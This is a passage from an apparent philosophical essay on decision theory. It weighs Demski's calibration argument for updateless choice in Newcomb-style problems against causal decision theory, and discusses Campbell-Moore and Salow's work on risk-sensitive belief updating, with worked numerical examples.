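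Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the procedure's followers match what happens when the process runs. The Smoking Lesion isn't calibrated for CDT, because an agent who knows that she follows CDT can't apply the general statistics to herself. Demski thinks it unfair to give agents false beliefs and then blame their procedure for the result. If a problem can't be calibrated for a procedure, he usually counts this in the procedure's favour, because its followers will never be in that situation. With an infallible predictor, for example, an agent who would leave the $1,000 never really faces an empty box.

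David Lewis rejected a requirement like this. He wanted decision theory to advise even agents who are somewhat irrational about themselves, and who may not know which theory they follow. Demski replies that this makes sense for an adviser, but that designers don't add flaws on purpose. He also grants that calibration is an idealisation, because real agents are often badly mistaken and have to learn how they behave.

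There are two ways to define calibration, and they favour different theories. Under observation calibration, an agent's beliefs must fit the statistics of what really happens, given her observation. This definition allows for a predictor who imagines her seeing something she never really sees. Subjective-state calibration also counts the occasions on which the predictor only imagines her. An agent who seems to see an empty box must then accept that she may be imaginary and that her choice may determine what a real agent finds. If she cares about that agent's money, she should leave the $1,000 even according to CDT, provided her probability of being imaginary is above about 0.001. Demski prefers observation calibration because it covers more problems, including those with predictors who can fool the agents they imagine, though he accepts that the two may turn out to be equally general.

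Neither definition shows that the $1,000 should stay in the box. To reach that conclusion, Demski also needs the premise that we should judge a procedure by its average payoff over the whole problem. Schwarz rejects this premise when he compares only agents who are already in the same situation.

MacAskill objects to judging by the prior even in ordinary cases. Suppose that someone's prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that the prior is used to rank policies, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" beats both fixed choices. Suppose she began 70% confident that she would like avocado better, and the sandwich she likes better is worth 10 and the other 6. Always choosing avocado then has an expected value of 8.8, while choosing by taste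 has a value of 10. Demski's reply works because no predictor is involved, so following the best policy leads to the same choice as conditioning on what she has tasted.

Demski concedes a real drawback, however. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point (with causal information, in CDT's case), but UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. In Omega's game with a digit of π, suppose two agents have worked out that the digit is odd, so Omega asks them for $100 and neither can win the $10,000. One started with a probability of 0.5 that the digit was even, so by her prior the policy of paying is worth $4,950. The other started at 0.001, so by hers it is worth −$89.90. They now have the same beliefs and the same options, but under UDT one should pay and the other should refuse. No procedure that uses only the decision-point can give both of them the advice that is best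 by their own priors. One could store the prior in the decision-point along with the current beliefs, but somebody would still have to decide which mathematical truths the prior should include.

### Choices that share a purpose

Demski also argues that we recognise an agent by many parts and choices that serve common purposes, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through the water or a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice therefore shouldn't set an agent's choices against one another. As one way to make this precise, he suggests that a procedure contains a conflict if some other procedure would be better for at least one of the decision-points involved and worse for none.

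By this standard, some agents who condition on everything they see are at fault. In the symmetrical version of the Curious Benefactor, where either result of the toss can lead to the prize, an agent who refuses to pay on both results would be better off at both decision-points if she paid on both.

The test gives no such result when the box is empty. If the agent changes from taking the $1,000 to leaving it, she is $1,000 worse off whenever she sees an empty box, but she sees one less often. She will count that as a gain only if, with the empty box in front of her, she still cares about how she would have done with a full one, and the causal theorist says she has no reason to care about that.

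Demski seems to accept something like this. He suggests that agents may be uncertain about what they value as well as about the facts, and that the shared purpose may leave some facts open. An agent who wants money in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be, can treat the result of Omega's coin toss as part of what she cares about and refuse to pay. She conditions on everything if she treats every fact this way, and is fully updateless if she treats none so. He says he hasn't worked out the details, but as it stands the argument allows either choice at the empty box, depending on what the agent values.

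### The best plan for changing one's beliefs

The same question arises about belief. Philosophers have tried to justify conditioning by showing that it makes an agent's probabilities as accurate as possible. One can ask locally which probability is best once a particular piece of evidence has arrived, or ask globally, beforehand, which complete plan for responding to evidence is best. If the agent maximises expected accuracy, both methods recommend conditioning.

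Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, show that the methods give different results for agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of her probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her instead of 5.

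Suppose that she thinks rain is 70% likely if the wind is in the east and 80% likely if it is in the west, and that the two winds are equally likely. Her probability of rain is then 0.75. The scores below use an accuracy measure that Campbell-Moore and Salow give for agents of this kind, on which 0 is perfect:

| When she makes the comparison | Conditioning on the wind | Staying at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
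| Before she knows the wind | −0.385 | −0.375 |
| After learning that it is in the east | −0.420 | −0.423 |
| After learning that it is in the west | −0.320 | −0.323 |

Beforehand, she thinks the best plan is to ignore the wind. Whichever wind she then observes, she does better by conditioning on it.

Campbell-Moore and Salow conclude that she should condition. They reject the principle that an agent must carry out the strategy she previously considered optimal, using the example of a choice between two lotteries with a hundred tickets. Safe pays $1 million on every ticket. Risky pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, the agent described above values Safe at 1 and Risky at 0.9901, so she plans to choose Safe. Once she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, Safe is still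 worth 1 but Risky is worth about 1.65, so she chooses Risky. A resolute chooser would keep to Safe, which Campbell-Moore and Salow find implausible. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines arguments for resoluteness on which an act is rational if it follows from a beneficial way of deliberating.

An updateless theorist could accept the verdict about the wind and the lottery and still leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty, because the agent's plan has no influence on the wind or her ticket, while her policy does affect whether she finds the box empty. But he needs more than the claim that leaving the money belongs to the best policy, since the wind and lottery cases show that the best plan can include an act the agent has good reason not to perform. He needs a premise that connects the two, such as Demski's claim that we should judge a choice by the average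 result, across the whole problem, for everyone who chooses that way. The causal theorist needs the premise that only what can still happen matters to a choice, and she has to accept that people who reason as she does will usually find the large box empty. MacAskill's reconciliation relies on the causal theorist's premise for acts, and adds that a rational disposition may produce irrational acts.
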